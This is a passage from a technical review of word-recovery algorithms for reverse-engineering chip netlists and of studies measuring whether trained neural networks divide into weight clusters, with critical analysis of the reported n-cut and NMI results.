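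No edge joins two bits of the same register, so grouping the flip-flops by register cuts all eight edges and gives an n-cut of 3, the worst possible value for three groups. Grouping them by chain cuts no edges. A density-based method would return the chains, each of which mixes bits from all three registers.

An alternative is to group flip-flops by the neighbors they share, whether or not they connect to each other. *Overview of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, 2020) describes one such method, shared nearest neighbors, which puts two nodes in the same cluster if they share more than a chosen number of neighbors. Azriel's group used it to separate the stages of a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash. The method suits circuits that mix their bits thoroughly. If every bit of B depended on all four bits of A, any two bits of B would share four neighbors, but in the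 copying circuit they share none.

### Grouping signals with similar surroundings

Meade and colleagues compare the logic that produces each signal. The bits of one number usually go through the same computation, so the gates that feed them should form similar patterns. These gates make up a signal's fan-in tree, which a program finds by tracing the wires backward for a chosen number of steps. The researchers tested three methods:

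- REWIND picks a signal at random and compares its fan-in tree with those of other signals, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Every ungrouped signal that scores above a threshold joins the same word. The program then picks another ungrouped signal and repeats the process.
- REBUS starts from words that the analyst already knows, such as the chip's inputs. It follows two bits of a word forward to the signals they feed, and puts two of these signals in the same word if their fan-in trees are similar enough.
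- REPCA describes each signal with a list of numbers, such as the sizes of its fan-in and fan-out at several depths and its distance from the nearest flip-flop. It reduces the list to three coordinates with principal component analysis, a standard method for summarizing correlated measurements, and groups signals that lie close together. The cutoff depends on how many words the analyst expects.

Meade and colleagues complain that researchers had "almost never agreed on the metric" for judging such groupings. Some earlier work reported the sizes of the groups, or how much of the circuit they covered, without checking whether the groups were correct. Another study counted the complete words its method had found. This count can reward bad merges, because a method that puts all the bits of words A and B in one group could get credit for finding both.

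They therefore used normalized mutual information (NMI) and compared their methods with a baseline that groups flip-flops by shared control signals. Their test circuits were two encryption cores, AES and RSA, and two microcontrollers, the MSP430 and the MC8051. The table gives the average NMI over many settings, with a range where it varied with the depth of the fan-in tree. The last column gives the NMI of a partition that leaves every flip-flop in its own group, calculated for this report from the number of flip-flops and the entropy of the true words given in their paper.

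| Circuit | Flip-flops | True words | Control signals | REWIND | REBUS | REPCA | Every flip-flop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 6,720 | 405 | 0.19 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| MSP430 | 734 | 133 | 0.59 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| MC8051 | 578 | 121 | 0.47 | 0.57–0.82 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| RSA | 295 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

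REBUS had the best average on three of the four circuits, and Meade and colleagues conclude that it can consistently partition a netlist with modest accuracy. But on those three circuits, it scored almost exactly what a program would get for grouping nothing, and the other methods mostly scored lower. The small RSA core was the only circuit on which any method clearly did better than grouping nothing, and the simple control signal baseline did best there.

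REBUS may get its scores by leaving most flip-flops ungrouped, since it joins only signals that it reaches from known words and that pass the comparison. REWIND's results on the MSP430 also fit this explanation, because its NMI rose with the similarity threshold, and a stricter threshold joins fewer signals. A method can raise its NMI by splitting signals into too many groups, and its count of complete words by merging too many signals together.

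The methods may still find something useful despite these figures. A program that correctly joins half the bits of each word but makes some bad merges could help an analyst more than a do-nothing partition with the same NMI. The averages also include poor settings. REWIND's best settings beat REBUS on both microcontrollers, but an analyst with an unknown chip would have no answer key for choosing them. For REPCA, Meade and colleagues tried expected word counts from 4 to 200, so they never tried the AES core's true count of 405.

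The similarity score comes from an earlier program, RELIC, which looks for the registers that control a circuit. Azriel and colleagues report that a faster version of RELIC was 24% to 100% accurate on designs of 4,000 to 50,000 gates. They attribute much of the uncertainty about both programs to the settings users have to choose.

REWIND also becomes much slower as it traces fan-in trees back more steps. On the AES core, it took 146 seconds with two steps and 4,578 seconds with five, and it did not finish within the two-hour limit with six. REBUS took between 10 and 20 seconds at every depth.

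### DANA: following data between registers

DANA, by Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), removes all the logic between the flip-flops, leaving a graph that shows only which flip-flops feed which others. It then looks for flip-flops that receive data from the same registers and send data to the same registers, instead of comparing fan-in trees.

Because DANA compares groups rather than single flip-flops, it can handle the copying circuit. If it has already grouped the four bits of A, perhaps because they share a control signal, then all four bits of B have the same predecessor, register A, so they belong together. Once B is complete, the bits of C share a predecessor too.

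Xu and Pagliarini explain that DANA has nine such rules, called passes, which merge or split groups. It runs them repeatedly in different combinations and chooses the final grouping by majority vote. This removes the need to choose a tracing depth or similarity threshold for each netlist.

Later work gives the procedure better starting points. *Leveraging FPGA Primitives to Improve Word Reconstruction during Netlist Reverse Engineering*, by McKendrick, Simpson and colleagues, uses the ready-made components of reprogrammable chips (FPGAs). Some of these components have connections that already carry whole words. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023), a study of a real FPGA design, locates adders by searching for carry chains, rows of linked gates that pass a carry from one digit to the next. The order of the gates in a chain also helps an analyst recover the order of the bits.

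### Adding positions on the chip

An analyst who photographs a chip to recover its netlist also learns where every flip-flop is. *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information* (Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) groups the elements of FPGA designs by combining the distance between two elements with a measure of how many changes are needed to turn the wiring around one into the wiring around the other. The groups had an average NMI of 0.73 on designs that included processors, arithmetic units and communication circuits. Xu and Pagliarini note that most of these designs had fewer than 10,000 cells, and that the method used a fixed distance threshold, which may not suit chips of other sizes.

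LADA, the method of Xu and Pagliarini, adds positions to DANA. While DANA is running, LADA blocks merges between groups that are far apart and splits between groups that are close together. Afterward, it looks for registers that DANA broke into pieces. It scores pairs of groups on six features with fixed weights, and merges those that score above 0.75:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Similar predecessors | 0.25 |
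| Similar successors | 0.15 |
| Flip-flops near each other on the chip | 0.20 |
| Same immediate clock wire | 0.10 |
| Same original clock source | 0.20 |
| Similar numbers of predecessors and successors | 0.10 |

DANA requires exact matches between sets of predecessors or successors, but LADA measures how much the sets overlap. If one group has predecessors P, Q, R and S and another has P, Q and R, the overlap is 3/4. This helps when synthesis has changed the logic around a few bits of a register. A final step splits groups that seem to contain several registers, under strict conditions meant to prevent unnecessary splits.

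The improvement over DANA was largest on the nine designs that Xu and Pagliarini used to choose LADA's settings. On the 60 other designs they tested, the average NMI rose only from 0.871 with DANA to 0.896 with LADA. It increased for 37 of these designs and decreased for 18, by less than 0.01 in half of those 18. The gain was smaller partly because DANA already scored above 0.90 on 31 of the 60 designs.

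In a second experiment, Xu and Pagliarini measured how much both methods depend on clock gating by synthesizing every design with and without it and comparing the average NMI. Clock gating is a common way to save power. It stops the clock signal to a register whenever the register's contents don't need to change, so flip-flops in the same register often share a clock wire that other registers don't use.

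| Designs | Clock gating | DANA | LADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANA's 9 test designs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.951 |
| DANA's 9 test designs | No | 0.557 | 0.648 |
| 60 other designs | Yes | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| 60 other designs | No | 0.525 | 0.574 |

Using clock gating raised LADA's NMI by about 0.3, much more than using positions did. Without clock gating, LADA's results also became erratic, with an NMI more than 0.8 below DANA's on one design and 0.73 above it on another. A single encryption circuit accounted for most of LADA's average gain on DANA's nine designs.

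Clock gating is common in real chips, so the higher scores with it are relevant in practice. But much of DANA's success comes from clock wires that nearly identify the registers, rather than from the general pattern of connections. Trained weights have no equivalent of a clock wire, so the scores without clock gating better indicate what a method might find in them.

### Reproducing the results

Few of these results are easy to check. Karadağ and colleagues found that only 31 of the 187 papers in their survey came with public artifacts, such as code or data. Two papers shared an artifact, which left 30 to test. Research assistants spent at least six hours on an artifact before concluding they couldn't run it or reproduce its key results. They reproduced key results for seven papers.

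The other 23 artifacts did not necessarily give wrong results. Only 18 papers had an available artifact, testable results and tools that ran. Most of the 11 failures among them were due to missing test netlists, labeled data or scoring programs.

DANA and GraphClusNet were both among those 11. However, Xu and Pagliarini ran DANA's code on the same nine designs, which they resynthesized with a different gate library, and got an average NMI of 0.858, compared with 0.88 in the original paper. DANA's results therefore seem to hold up reasonably well, even though its artifact did not contain enough to reproduce them directly.

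The papers by Cakir and Malik, Couch, Werner and Weber are not among the 31 with public artifacts. The evidence that density reveals functional blocks therefore comes largely from results that other researchers can't easily rerun.

Karadağ and colleagues also criticize almost all the algorithms for assuming that the netlist contains no errors. Dust or damage to a layer can hide a wire in the photographs. One missing wire may hardly affect a cluster of thousands of gates, but it matters more to a method that requires exact matches, because it can change a flip-flop's list of predecessors.

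Other methods assume that a circuit's control logic forms a small, separate strongly connected component, which is a set of gates in which a signal can travel from any gate to any other. In the design that *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* examined, a single component contained more than 5,000 gates because feedback had joined the control logic to the rest of the circuit.

### What optimization does to module boundaries

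Many tests also use unoptimized netlists, which leave the module boundaries intact. On a commercial chip, optimization can blur them in several ways.

Suppose one module computes *x* AND *y* and sends the result to another module, which uses a second AND gate to combine it with *z*. An optimizing program can replace both gates with one three-input AND gate, which then belongs partly to each module.

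Sharing has a similar effect. If two modules each compute the same function of the same signals, the program can delete one copy and send the output of the other to both modules. The remaining gate could be assigned equally well to either module. The change also adds connections between the modules, which reduces the difference in density that a clustering algorithm relies on.

Optimization can also make copies of the same module look different. If a design never uses one of a module's functions, optimization can remove the gates for it, and the remaining circuit may no longer match the version in an analyst's library. Meade and colleagues describe a case in which WordRev, an earlier program that traces words through a netlist, recovered only four bits of certain six-bit words under one synthesis setting. WordRev's developers suspected that the optimization was responsible.

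These changes limit the score that any partitioning method can achieve. Suppose 10% of a chip's gates come from two modules each, and the answer key assigns each of these gates to one of the two at random. Even a perfect method would get about half of them wrong and score about 95%. Those errors would come from the answer key, so a fair test would have to let a gate belong to more than one module.

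If a clustering algorithm fails on an optimized chip, researchers can check the designer's code to see what the algorithm missed. Karadağ and colleagues propose testing new and existing methods on complex netlists that contain realistic errors and were produced with several optimization strategies.

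## Weight clusters in image classifiers

A trained neural network has no designer's code to check its clusters against, but researchers can compare it with copies whose weights are shuffled within each layer. If the network divides into clusters more cleanly than the copies do, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) used graph clustering to look for modules in multilayer perceptrons trained on small images. A year later, Filan and colleagues published a larger study that added convolutional networks. Others had sorted neurons into modules, but according to Filan and colleagues, none had shown that trained networks were more modular than untrained ones, or than networks with the same weights shuffled. The networks in both studies are small by current standards.

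### The experiments

Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on two collections of 28-by-28-pixel images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained small convolutional networks, with three convolutional layers of 64 channels, on the same images. For a harder task, they trained a version of VGG-16, a deeper convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs in ten classes. They also downloaded six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs.

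They trained some of their own networks without regularization, meaning no extra measure to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. They trained others with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, or with an L1 or L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute or squared weights to the error that training minimizes. They did five runs for each condition. They measured every network after ordinary training and again after a further period in which they pruned 90% of the weights. Pruning reduced accuracy little or not at all, and the MNIST perceptrons classified about 98% of test images correctly both before and after it.

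To score a network, they converted it to a weight graph, ran spectral clustering with 12 clusters, and computed the n-cut. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled copy from scratch, and they did this 50 times. (For convolutional networks they shuffled the edges between channels, so each slice of a filter stayed whole but joined a different pair of channels.)

This gives two measures. Absolute clusterability is how low the n-cut is, and relative clusterability is how much lower it is than the n-cuts of the shuffled copies. A network can be high on one and low on the other. Before pruning, the MNIST perceptrons trained with an L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 9.06, compared with 10.2 to 10.4 for untrained perceptrons, so training had made them more clusterable in absolute terms. But their shuffled copies averaged 6.50, which means that the L1 penalty had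 produced weights that cluster easily even when shuffled, and that the trained arrangement of those weights was less clusterable than a random one.

For relative clusterability, Filan and colleagues report a one-sided p-value. They calculate it by adding one to the number of shuffled copies that score at least as well as the network, then dividing by the number of copies plus one. A network that scores better than all 50 copies gets 1/51, just under 0.02. Their tables show how many of the five runs did this. If the weights were arranged randomly, the chance of all five runs doing it would be about 1 in 345 million.

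### Perceptrons pass and most convolutional networks do not

The table gives averages over five runs. Dividing an n-cut by 12, the number of clusters, gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads out of it.

| Network | Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Share leaving | Share leaving in shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | No regularization, unpruned | 10.024 | 10.165 | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
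| Perceptron, MNIST | Dropout, pruned | 8.350 | 9.247 | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | Dropout, pruned | 8.110 | 9.131 | 68% | 76% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | No regularization, unpruned | 10.687 | 10.673 | 89% | 89% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | No regularization, pruned | 10.462 | 10.034 | 87% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | No regularization, unpruned | 8.189 | 3.819 | 68% | 32% | 0 of 5 |
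| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, pruned | 6.341 | 7.977 | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |

On MNIST, the perceptrons trained with dropout and then pruned gave the best relative result. About 70% of the edge weight in their clusters leads to other clusters, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies and about 92% if edges were placed without regard to the clusters. The trained arrangement of the weights accounts for about a third of the drop from 92% to 70%. The rest remains after shuffling and comes from the layers, the sizes of the weights, and the algorithm's search for the best division.

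The difference from the shuffled copies is about 23 standard deviations, far too large to be luck. It could still have a cause other than modules, because shuffling also changes each neuron's total weight.

Excluding networks with an L1 or L2 penalty, whose scores are hard to interpret, the perceptrons beat all 50 copies in 40 of 40 measurements, the small convolutional networks in 3 of 40, and the VGG networks in 5 of 20. All five VGG successes came from networks trained with both dropout and pruning. (With an L2 penalty added, VGG networks succeeded in 4 of 5 measurements.) The small convolutional networks trained with dropout and pruning failed in all ten runs.

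CHAI (2021), the Berkeley research center where several members of the team worked, reported in a public summary that networks trained with pruning and dropout are "in many conditions" significantly more clusterable than random networks with the same weights. The claim is accurate, but a reader could easily miss how much it depends on the qualifier "in many conditions."

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), from the same group, defines the n-cut with a factor of one half, so the 8.350 in the table would be 4.175 under that definition.

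### Networks that cluster worse than their shuffled copies

The small convolutional networks got 0 of 5 both before and after pruning, but they scored almost the same as their shuffled copies before pruning and about 11 standard deviations worse after it. The VGG networks without regularization also got 0 of 5, and their n-cut was more than twice that of their copies.

A one-sided test checks only whether a network's n-cut is unusually low compared with those of its shuffled copies. A network whose n-cut falls in the middle of its copies' has a p-value of about 0.5, and one whose n-cut is higher than every copy's has a p-value of 1. Neither is below 0.02, so the test counts both as failures and doesn't distinguish between them. A two-sided test would treat an n-cut higher than every copy's as just as unusual as one lower than every copy's.

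Trained networks are often less clusterable than their shuffled copies. The 2021 tables for perceptrons, small convolutional networks and VGG cover 42 combinations of dataset, regularization and pruning under standard training. In 25 of them, the average trained network had a higher n-cut than the average shuffled copy. Filan and colleagues report both averages, and their conclusion mentions that L1 and L2 penalties sometimes produce "remarkably unclusterable networks". But the small convolutional networks also had a higher average n-cut than their shuffled copies after pruning without any penalty.

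It isn't clear why a trained network would cluster worse than chance. Training may concentrate weight on a few channels that connect to everything, which would make the network hard to divide. Shuffling would spread that weight over other channels. The trained network's worse score would then be evidence against modules. In other cases, though, the shuffled copies probably score well for a reason unrelated to modules.

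### Very low scores from tiny groups

The n-cut counts a tiny cluster as much as a huge one, so an algorithm can get an excellent score by splitting off tiny groups with almost no connection to the rest of the network.

Suppose three neurons have two edges of strength 1 among them, and their edges to all other neurons add up to 0.1. The volume of this group is 4.1 and its cut is 0.1, so it adds only 0.024 to the n-cut. If the algorithm finds eleven such groups and puts all the remaining neurons in the twelfth cluster, the total is about 0.27. The algorithm has then separated only 33 neurons and left the rest undivided, but the score makes the network look extremely modular because, on average, only 2% of a cluster's edge weight leaves it.

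In Filan and colleagues' experiments, a few perceptrons trained with an L2 penalty had n-cuts near zero, apparently because small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected. The researchers thought these scores did not reflect the clusterability of the bulk of each network, so they retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

They describe no such step for the shuffled copies, some of which have very low scores. Pruned VGG networks with an L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 4.701, and their shuffled copies averaged 0.741, so only about 6% of edge weight left its cluster. The penalty probably left a few large weights among many tiny ones, which would explain the low score better than twelve well-separated modules forming by chance. When shuffling puts the large weights in random places, some of them join neurons that have no other strong connection, and each of these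 pairs or small groups makes a nearly perfect cluster. In a trained network, the large weights are more likely to meet at the same neurons, since a strong input to a neuron is of little use unless the neuron also has a strong output.

The same thing may have happened to the VGG networks without regularization, whose copies averaged 3.819. Batch normalization could be partly responsible in these networks. The graph construction divides a channel's incoming weights by the standard deviation of the channel's output, so a channel whose output hardly varies can end up with very large edge weights.

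If this explanation is right, the comparison of 8.189 with 3.819 isn't evidence that VGG networks are modular or that they are less modular than chance. Replacing the trained networks that had detached groups, but keeping the shuffled copies that had them, also biases the comparison for L2 perceptrons against the trained networks.

Very small clusters could also make a trained network look more clustered than it is. Before pruning, the small convolutional networks trained on MNIST with an L2 penalty had an average n-cut of 8.050, compared with 10.252 for their copies, and in every run the network had a lower n-cut than all 50 copies. After pruning, the networks had the higher average, 10.754 compared with 9.764. Since the networks lost their advantage when the smallest weights were removed, the cluster structure may never have involved much of the network. The sizes of the twelve clusters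 would help settle this, and studies that report n-cuts should report cluster sizes too.

### The number of clusters

Twelve is an arbitrary number of clusters, so Filan and colleagues also tested 2, 4, 7 and 10 on pruned perceptrons, with and without dropout. They trained ten networks for each combination of dataset and dropout and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. The trained network was more clusterable than all 320 copies in 116 of 120 comparisons with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but in none of the 40 comparisons with two clusters.

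The table shows the n-cuts of MNIST perceptrons trained with dropout, converted to shares. The last row comes from the main experiment, which used five networks and 50 copies of each.

| Clusters | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled | Difference (percentage points) | Share if edges ignored equal-sized clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.6% | 16.2% | −0.4 | 50% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 51.0% | 5.0 | 75% |
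| 7 | 60.3% | 67.3% | 7.0 | 86% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 74.2% | 7.3 | 90% |
| 12 | 69.6% | 77.1% | 7.5 | 92% |

With two clusters, the networks look well separated in absolute terms, since only a sixth of the edge weight leaves its cluster. This is probably because the algorithm cuts between two layers, in both the trained networks and their shuffled copies. Even if every weight were the same, splitting such a perceptron after its first hidden layer would give an n-cut of 0.337. The trained networks had average n-cuts of 0.312 to 0.333, and their shuffled copies 0.312 to 0.330.

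Shuffling weights within layers can't change the score of a cut between layers, because the total edge strength between any two layers stays the same. With such a cut, a trained network can't score better than its shuffled copies, however modular it is, so its failure to do so at two clusters is weak evidence against modules. With more clusters, the algorithm has to divide the layers themselves, and the arrangement of the weights then affects the score.

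Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any number of clusters that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons. The results for perceptrons divided into 4 to 12 clusters support this, but they don't indicate how many modules a perceptron has, if any. A network with seven real modules, for example, might show the largest difference at seven clusters. In the perceptrons, the difference grows quickly at first as the number of clusters increases, then levels off without a peak.

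### Networks trained on ImageNet

The six ImageNet networks matter more than the others because researchers had trained them for accuracy on a difficult task, without considering clusters. They belong to three families of deep convolutional network: VGG, ResNet and Inception. Clustering was less stable on these large graphs, so Filan and colleagues ran k-means from 100 random starts instead of the usual 10. They also used 100 shuffled copies instead of 50.

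| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Share leaving | Share leaving in shuffled copies | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 22 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 61.1% | 63.8% | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 52.7% | 53.1% | about 60 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34.4% | 34.9% | about 60 |
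| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 24.2% | 24.5% | 5 |

Five of the networks beat all 100 of their copies and have a p-value of 0.01. Inception-V3 has a p-value of 0.02 because one of its copies did at least as well. The differences in share vary much more across the six networks than the p-values do, from 0.3 to 5 percentage points.

The number of standard deviations is also a poor guide to the size of the difference. ResNet-50 is about 60 standard deviations from its copies because the copies hardly vary, yet the difference is only half a percentage point. ResNet-18 has the largest difference of the six but the smallest number of standard deviations. The experiment used only one trained version of each network, so it can't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

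ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 have by far the lowest absolute n-cuts of the six networks, but shuffling their weights raises these n-cuts only slightly. If edges were independent of the clusters, the expected n-cut would be 11. ResNet-50 is 6.88 below that, and its shuffled copies are 6.82 below. Its low n-cut must therefore come mostly from the architecture and the sizes of the weights in each layer.

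Depth alone can have this effect. In a hypothetical network with 48 layers in a row and the same total edge strength between every two neighboring layers, grouping the layers into twelve blocks of four gives an n-cut of about 2.8, whatever the individual weights are. Only 23% of edge weight leaves its cluster, but the clusters are just consecutive layers, which can be identified from the architecture alone. Real networks have layers of unequal strength, and ResNets also have connections that skip layers, so their scores will differ.

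Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low n-cut to its "modular architecture" of repeated blocks with parallel branches. The scores of the shuffled copies are consistent with this explanation. Filan reprints the ImageNet results in the doctoral dissertation *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), but omits this explanation and observes only that all six networks are relatively clusterable.

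### How modular the networks are

In the 2021 experiments, pruned perceptrons without an L1 or L2 penalty were more clusterable than their shuffled copies in every run, which gives some support to the title of *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*. But they are far from modular in the engineering sense. The 32-bit multiplier from the previous section has about 6,000 gates and 128 wires to the rest of the chip, so at most about 1% of its edge ends lead outside. In the best MNIST perceptrons, 70% of a cluster's edge ends lead outside it.

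The comparison is slightly biased against the perceptrons, because the n-cut adds up absolute weights and so counts many small weights as much as one large weight with the same total. Suppose a neuron has one edge of strength 1 to its own cluster and 100 edges of strength 0.01 to other clusters. By absolute weight, half of its connections lead outside. But if the neurons at the other ends vary independently and by similar amounts, the 100 small inputs largely cancel out and account for only about 1% of the variation in the neuron's input. The clusters in a trained network might therefore be more independent than the n-cut suggests. They might also be less independent, since a few modest weights between clusters can carry information that the network needs.

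Filan and colleagues conclude that clusterability is widespread, and they take this as a hopeful sign that networks are also modular, at least in some sense. The claim that clusterability is widespread is well supported for perceptrons but overstated for convolutional networks, where the result depends on the architecture and training method, and the ImageNet differences are real but small. Filan and colleagues also caution that they studied only image classifiers.

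The experiments compare only the partitions' scores. Even where a network clearly beats its shuffled copies, they don't establish whether a second run of the algorithm would group the same neurons together, or whether two networks trained on the same images would have similar clusters. Filan doubts that one node per neuron is necessarily the right way to turn a network into a graph, and suggests trying other clustering algorithms to see which finds the most relevant structure. At the end of the dissertation's chapter on these measurements, Filan acknowledges that the clusters had not yet been shown to have "any functional relevance".

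## What makes trained weights more or less clusterable

The training algorithm, the pruning or the structure of the task could make a perceptron more clusterable than its shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues tried to separate these causes with smaller experiments, and other researchers have tried to produce modules on purpose.

### Learning and memorizing

Filan and colleagues tested whether training makes weights more clusterable even when the network learns nothing. They trained perceptrons on images of random noise with random labels from 0 to 9. With 60,000 images, accuracy on the training images stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. Before pruning, these networks were no more clusterable than untrained ones. After pruning, they were as clusterable as their shuffled copies, and none of the 20 networks was more clusterable than all 50 of its copies. Training for 1,000 passes through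 the data instead of 20 made no difference.

A later experiment made memorization possible by using only 3,000 images and training for 100 passes before pruning and 100 more during it. All ten networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and each was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. Dropout makes memorization harder, and the ten networks trained with it averaged only 21% accuracy. Six of them were more clusterable than all their copies.

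Weight updates and pruning do not make a network more clusterable unless it also fits its data, but the data need not contain any pattern to learn. Networks that memorized random labels had a slightly larger advantage over their shuffled copies than networks trained on handwritten digits, even though random labels have no sub-problems for a module to solve. A low n-cut relative to shuffled copies is therefore weak evidence that a network has divided its task into parts.

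The networks that memorized noise images were clusterable even though every pixel of those images varies. This counts against the explanation that clusterability comes from pixels that rarely vary. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, so their weights get little training and might stand out in the graph for that reason.

### The pattern of connections and their strengths

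Pruning could create clusters just by deleting the connections between them. To test whether clusterability depends on the strengths of the surviving connections as well as their pattern, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights of pruned perceptrons trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with and without dropout.

The trained networks were also more clusterable than copies that kept the pattern of connections but shuffled their strengths, so the strengths matter. The pattern matters too, because these copies were more clusterable than copies with all their weights shuffled, especially for networks trained with dropout. But neither kind of shuffling preserves each neuron's total weight, so a few highly connected neurons could account for part of both effects.

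### Tasks with separable parts

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this by squeezing two MNIST images side by side into one. In the "different" version, the two digits are chosen at random and the label is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 beside a 5 has the label 2. A network could classify each digit separately and then combine the results. In the "same" version, both images show the same digit and the label is that digit, so processing the halves separately is less useful. They made the same two versions from Fashion-MNIST, using class numbers in place of digits.

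In another task, the network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output the values of 512 polynomials. Each polynomial is the sum of a different subset of the nine terms xⁱyʲ with exponents from 0 to 2. It would be efficient to compute each term once and reuse it in the 256 polynomials that contain it.

The table compares pruned perceptrons. For tasks with several training conditions, it shows only the networks trained without dropout or penalties. The difference, in percentage points, is how much more of the edge weight leaves its cluster in the shuffled copies than in the original networks.

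| Training data | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Difference | Runs that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, not learned | 9.336 | 9.326 | −0.1 | 0 of 10 |
| Random labels, memorized | 8.746 | 9.154 | 3.4 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST | 8.880 | 9.183 | 2.5 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST pairs, same | 8.923 | 9.036 | 0.9 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST pairs, different | 8.460 | 9.181 | 6.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs, same | 8.447 | 8.800 | 2.9 | 4 of 5 |
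| Fashion-MNIST pairs, different | 8.637 | 9.046 | 3.4 | 5 of 5 |
| Polynomials | 8.009 | 9.301 | 10.8 | 5 of 5 |

The MNIST pairs fit the hypothesis well, but the Fashion-MNIST pairs fit it less well because the difference barely changes and the networks trained on different images have the higher n-cut. The comparison is also confounded because adding two digits is harder than recognizing one digit shown twice. After pruning, the MNIST networks classified 94% of test images correctly in the "different" version and 99.5% in the "same" version. A better control would be an equally hard task that forces the network to mix the halves early.

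The polynomial networks have the largest difference in the table, which shows that clusterability is not limited to networks trained on images. But their graph has 2 inputs and 512 outputs, so the size of the difference isn't directly comparable with the others.

For small convolutional networks, the researchers put the two images in separate input channels instead of side by side, because these networks treat every position in an image alike. The networks trained on different images were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies in 4 of 20 measurements, while the networks trained on matching images never were. A separable task therefore seems to help a little, but not enough to make these networks reliably clusterable.

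In experiments by Filan and colleagues, networks trained on two unrelated kinds of input were not more clusterable than networks trained on either kind alone, as they should have been if regions of a network specialize in different kinds of input. The experiments mixed MNIST with LINES, a set of images of vertical lines labeled by the number of lines. In one mixture, every class contained both kinds of image. In the other, classes 0 to 4 came from LINES and classes 5 to 9 from MNIST.

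The mixtures' n-cuts fell between those of the two original datasets. Without dropout, they were 7.36 for LINES, 7.96 for the first mixture, 8.26 for the second and 8.88 for MNIST. The second mixture should have been the easiest to split, since its two kinds of image shared no classes, but its n-cut was higher than the first's. The researchers caution that LINES is very artificial and that networks trained on it with dropout reached only 30% test accuracy. They also report no shuffled copies for this experiment. Still, the result counts against the simple idea that each kind of input gets its own region.

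### Penalizing an eigenvalue

If clusters don't form reliably, one can try to force them during training. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, but a partition changes in jumps as nodes switch groups. Filan and colleagues therefore used the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, the matrix used in spectral clustering.

Their reason is the Cheeger inequality. Let h be the lowest value, over all ways to split a graph in two, of the cut divided by the volume of the smaller side. If λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue, then

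λ₂/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ₂)

For the two joined triangles from the first section, λ₂ is 0.205 and h is 1/7, or 0.143, which lies between the bounds of 0.103 and 0.640. Reducing λ₂ toward zero lowers the upper bound on h, which guarantees that a good split exists. A similar inequality relates the k-th eigenvalue to divisions into k groups.

An eigenvalue also shows which edges to change. In the triangles, slightly strengthening the joining edge raises λ₂ by 0.124 per unit of added strength, while strengthening any other edge lowers λ₂ slightly. A training step that reduces λ₂ therefore weakens the joining edge and strengthens the rest. Before computing the eigenvalues, the researchers rescaled each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to a standard size, so that a network couldn't lower the penalty just by rescaling them.

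They tested the penalty on small perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They trained ten networks with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and ten without it.

| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.020 | 10.035 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
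| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies even more than that of the trained networks, so it must have worked mostly by changing the sizes of the weights. With pruning, it improved relative clusterability, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%. These results only partly support Filan and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty makes networks more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms with little loss of accuracy.

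### Starting with clusters

A method that takes less computation changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About nine in ten pairs have different tags, so the average size of a weight stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1). They then trained the network as usual.

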